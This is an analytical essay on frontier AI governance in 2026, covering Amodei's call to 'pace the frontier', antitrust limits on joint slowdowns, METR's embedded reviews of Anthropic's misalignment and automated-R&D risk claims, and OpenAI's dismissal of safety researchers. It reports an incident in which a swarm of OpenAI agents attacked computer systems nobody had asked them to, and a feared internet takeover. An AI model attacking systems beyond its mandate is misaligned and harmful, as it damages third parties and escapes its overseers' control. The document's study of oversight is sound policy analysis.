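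California has since begun to build on its first law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that month, creating state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Neither law restores the compulsory audits that legislators cut from SB 53, but they would make it easier to do so, because the state would have a list of people qualified to carry them out. The new laws suggest that developers and legislators did not treat SB 53 as a ceiling on regulation.

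SB 53 sets a minimum, and other states can require more, but a federal law that overrode state laws could still set a maximum. The override in the Obernolte-Trahan draft would at least expire after three years, and companies would accept regular audits in exchange. A permanent override attached to rules like California's would do what the critics fear, because states could no longer correct a standard that companies had largely written themselves.

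Developers' responses to stronger bills will be better evidence of their motives than their responses to SB 53. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is hard to interpret because the law required little that Anthropic was not already doing. A company could have supported it either to restrain free riders or to avoid something stricter. Those motives would probably lead to different responses to a bill like Warner's, which would let a public board set the standards and see every new model before release.

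Researchers could run a second test by grading the frameworks again on SaferAI's 65 criteria once the American laws have been in force for a year or two, checking in particular whether companies have replaced "will" with "may". If the promises have become more specific, legislators will have been right to make them enforceable, but if they have become vaguer, companies will have responded to the threat of lawsuits by promising less.

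## Can competing companies hold one another to restraint?

On 12 September 2026, while bills to regulate frontier AI were stuck in Congress, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because developers were using it to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

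Amodei saw little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He did not ask companies to stop training models.

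His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other developers. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements he had in mind. He expected a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to be the easiest to reach, testing models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be the hardest.

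Employees of frontier developers had already asked for something similar. In July, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They described each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work, which is in effect the pollution game. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development.

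Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all responded favourably on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took a different view in an essay summarised in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). He rejects government review before release and warns that delaying a model "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.

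Three rivals agreed within a day, but this is weak evidence that a norm cascade had begun, because praising an essay requires no sacrifice. The only step a company could take alone was to admit evaluators, which is a much smaller sacrifice than releasing a model late. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Postponing the sale would not by itself have slowed any model, but a company with public shareholders will probably find a slowdown harder to justify.

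### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei's second step might break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

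Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developers.

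The legal risk also depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but high if they sign a contract to stop together. As a compromise, each company could separately hire the same auditor to run the tests and call the pauses. That would be easier to defend than a contract, but one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

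Firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for leaving make a joint pause credible, but they are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Antitrust law deliberately makes it hard for rivals to cooperate. When companies fix prices, each is tempted to undercut the others, and the public gains if one of them does. Companies in a joint slowdown are also tempted to break it, but the public may lose if one of them does. A judge would have to decide which kind of agreement the companies had made, knowing that companies have often cited safety to justify rules that mainly protected their profits.

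In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may also deter developers from milder forms of cooperation, such as testing models together, sharing safety information or pooling resources.

### The lawsuit and the waiver

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these chatbots. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make a subscription worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their evidence includes the essay, the favourable replies and the employees' statement from July. They accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI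 and Google violated antitrust laws* (AP, 2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

A few public replies are little evidence of an agreement, particularly if nobody settled how much to slow down or for how long. But even a weak lawsuit can deter companies. Felstead expects litigation to take years, and the law triples the damages. If a court found that a joint slowdown had cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million, tripled to $720 million.

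Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Altman was right that a company can take some steps alone, such as admitting evaluators, but a shared speed limit would require rivals to agree, so Amodei's concern applies there. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a commentary by Miller, a lawyer, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

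President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and said that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by leading companies to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

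The two requests are compatible, because an exemption would let companies act before any regulation was in place. But Ferguson had reason to be wary, because companies that could legally set joint limits themselves might lose interest in having a regulator set them.

Some legislators were more sympathetic. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had worked earlier in the year to include a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense bill. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill that would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

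### Guidance instead of an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed government guidance. Several recommended "business review letters", in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another wanted binding regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives would not keep the public safe. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so the answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

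The Justice Department and the FTC have a chance to provide such guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that both agencies are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

Guidance would not remove the risk, however. The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter what it will do, but state attorneys general can still bring cases, and so can private parties, such as the subscribers who sued in September. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, but he also thinks this solution is the least likely to pass soon. In an earlier Lawfare article, he suggested that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption that already covers sharing cybersecurity information.

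Companies can also copy one another's safeguards without making an agreement. Anthropic promises in its safety framework to make "a significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and would cost about the same to introduce. But it does not promise to delay a model until it has matched the safeguard. Matching can spread low-cost safeguards, but it won't get companies to delay their models.

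### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Even a lawful slowdown would fail if companies couldn't tell whether their rivals were keeping to it. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". Recent work at Anthropic by the evaluator METR gives some idea of how much outsiders can verify.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do so much harm, and less because of safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods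 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, so METR's agreement gives little reassurance about Anthropic's next models. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, which was critical, but did neither.

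Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive the promised employee-like access. METR published its first results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

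Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. The concern is sensible for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it means METR now sees much more than it can show, and readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they cannot examine. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, so Anthropic could not hide that it had withheld something important.

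Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. SE Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access, and that METR shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such close ties to a client would have to decline the audit.

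METR's published criticism suggests that it is more independent than Gyges allows. Anthropic's framework also requires that formal reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company and not be related to, dating or living with any of its employees. But the objection about authority still stands, because under the same framework Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous, it could publish that opinion, but Anthropic could still release the model.

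### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them, which is partly why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers attracted so much attention. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) dates the first press report to 1 October. A week later the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

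Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of the violations. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

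Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who leak secrets, and developers would stop letting evaluators in if they couldn't trust staff to respect limits on what to share. But OpenAI's other employees may not know where those limits are, because the company has not publicly explained what the three did wrong. The researchers feared that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, outside checks at OpenAI will be weaker even if the company was justified. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow independent monitors inside the company, an idea Altman had praised a month earlier.

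### How the companies would design a regulator

Evaluators lack authority, and agreements between companies may be illegal. Both problems suggest a need for government involvement. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the major developers' proposals, and the four designs below differ most in what happens when a model looks dangerous.

| Company | Who would oversee developers | Power over a release | Outside audits |
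|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency | Could block it | Yes, with assessors assigned at random |
| Google | A body that industry funds and government supervises | Developers certify their own models | Yearly, by established audit firms |
| OpenAI | States first, with a federal testing centre | Not specified | Yes, under state laws |
| Meta | The government, working with developers during training | None before release | Not mentioned |

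INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, is a useful standard for these designs. It was effective because its expert inspectors were independent, chief executives heard one another's grades, a regulator could close a plant, and operators shared liability for major accidents.

Anthropic's proposal includes the most important of these. Assigning assessors at random would stop companies from picking lenient ones, and an agency that could block a model would have the power METR lacks. But the proposal does not appear to include regular comparison between chief executives or shared liability for accidents. Anthropic also opposes a federal law that overrides state laws unless the federal law is at least as strict as the company's own proposal.

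Google's Federal AI Regulation Organization looks most like INPO because industry would fund it and the government would back it. It would be less like INPO in practice, because a developer with a much more capable model would certify it itself before release. Auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own process, so they could approve a company that carefully followed a poor one. The design has no expert inspectors to judge the safety of the model itself and no clear power to stop a release.

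Under the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states would require audits, safety frameworks and incident reports, and their laws would gradually lead to a national standard. Khan (2026) notes that this would build on recent and pending state laws, so it could begin without waiting for Congress. OpenAI would leave highly technical reviews to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but does not say whether the centre could halt a release. Without that power, the centre would have to rely on the developer to act on any danger it found.

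Meta's proposal is the weakest by INPO's standards, but it has the advantage that developers would give the government partly trained models and provide technical staff to help examine them. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent them. But Meta does not propose independent audits or say what the government could do if it found a problem.

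None of the four proposals, as Pielemeier and colleagues describe them, would make developers share the cost of one another's accidents. Cost sharing may be the most useful part of the nuclear system to copy, but it would be hard to introduce because careful developers would object to paying for reckless ones.

### Who would write the rules

Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objects that under such plans the largest companies would write the rules for everyone else. Trump's officials and investors have made similar criticisms. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier developers (Fortune, 2026). In its framework, Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

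This answers the complaint that regulation would crush small companies, but Cohere also objects to who decides. A large developer could exempt small rivals today and still define safety to suit its own methods, which those rivals would have to adopt as they grew. INPO's members faced the same temptation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote and enforced separate rules. An AI regulator would need enough experts of its own to reject a standard the leading companies drafted. Anthropic's proposed agency might have them, while the ability of Google's proposed body to reject such a standard would depend on how closely the government supervised it.

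Unlike nuclear operators, American AI developers also compete with companies in China. A strict American regulator could solve the antitrust problem and bind every American developer, but it could not bind Chinese companies. Amodei thinks a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". American officials who think the lead over China is already short are likely to doubt this, so his third step may determine how long any domestic agreement can last.
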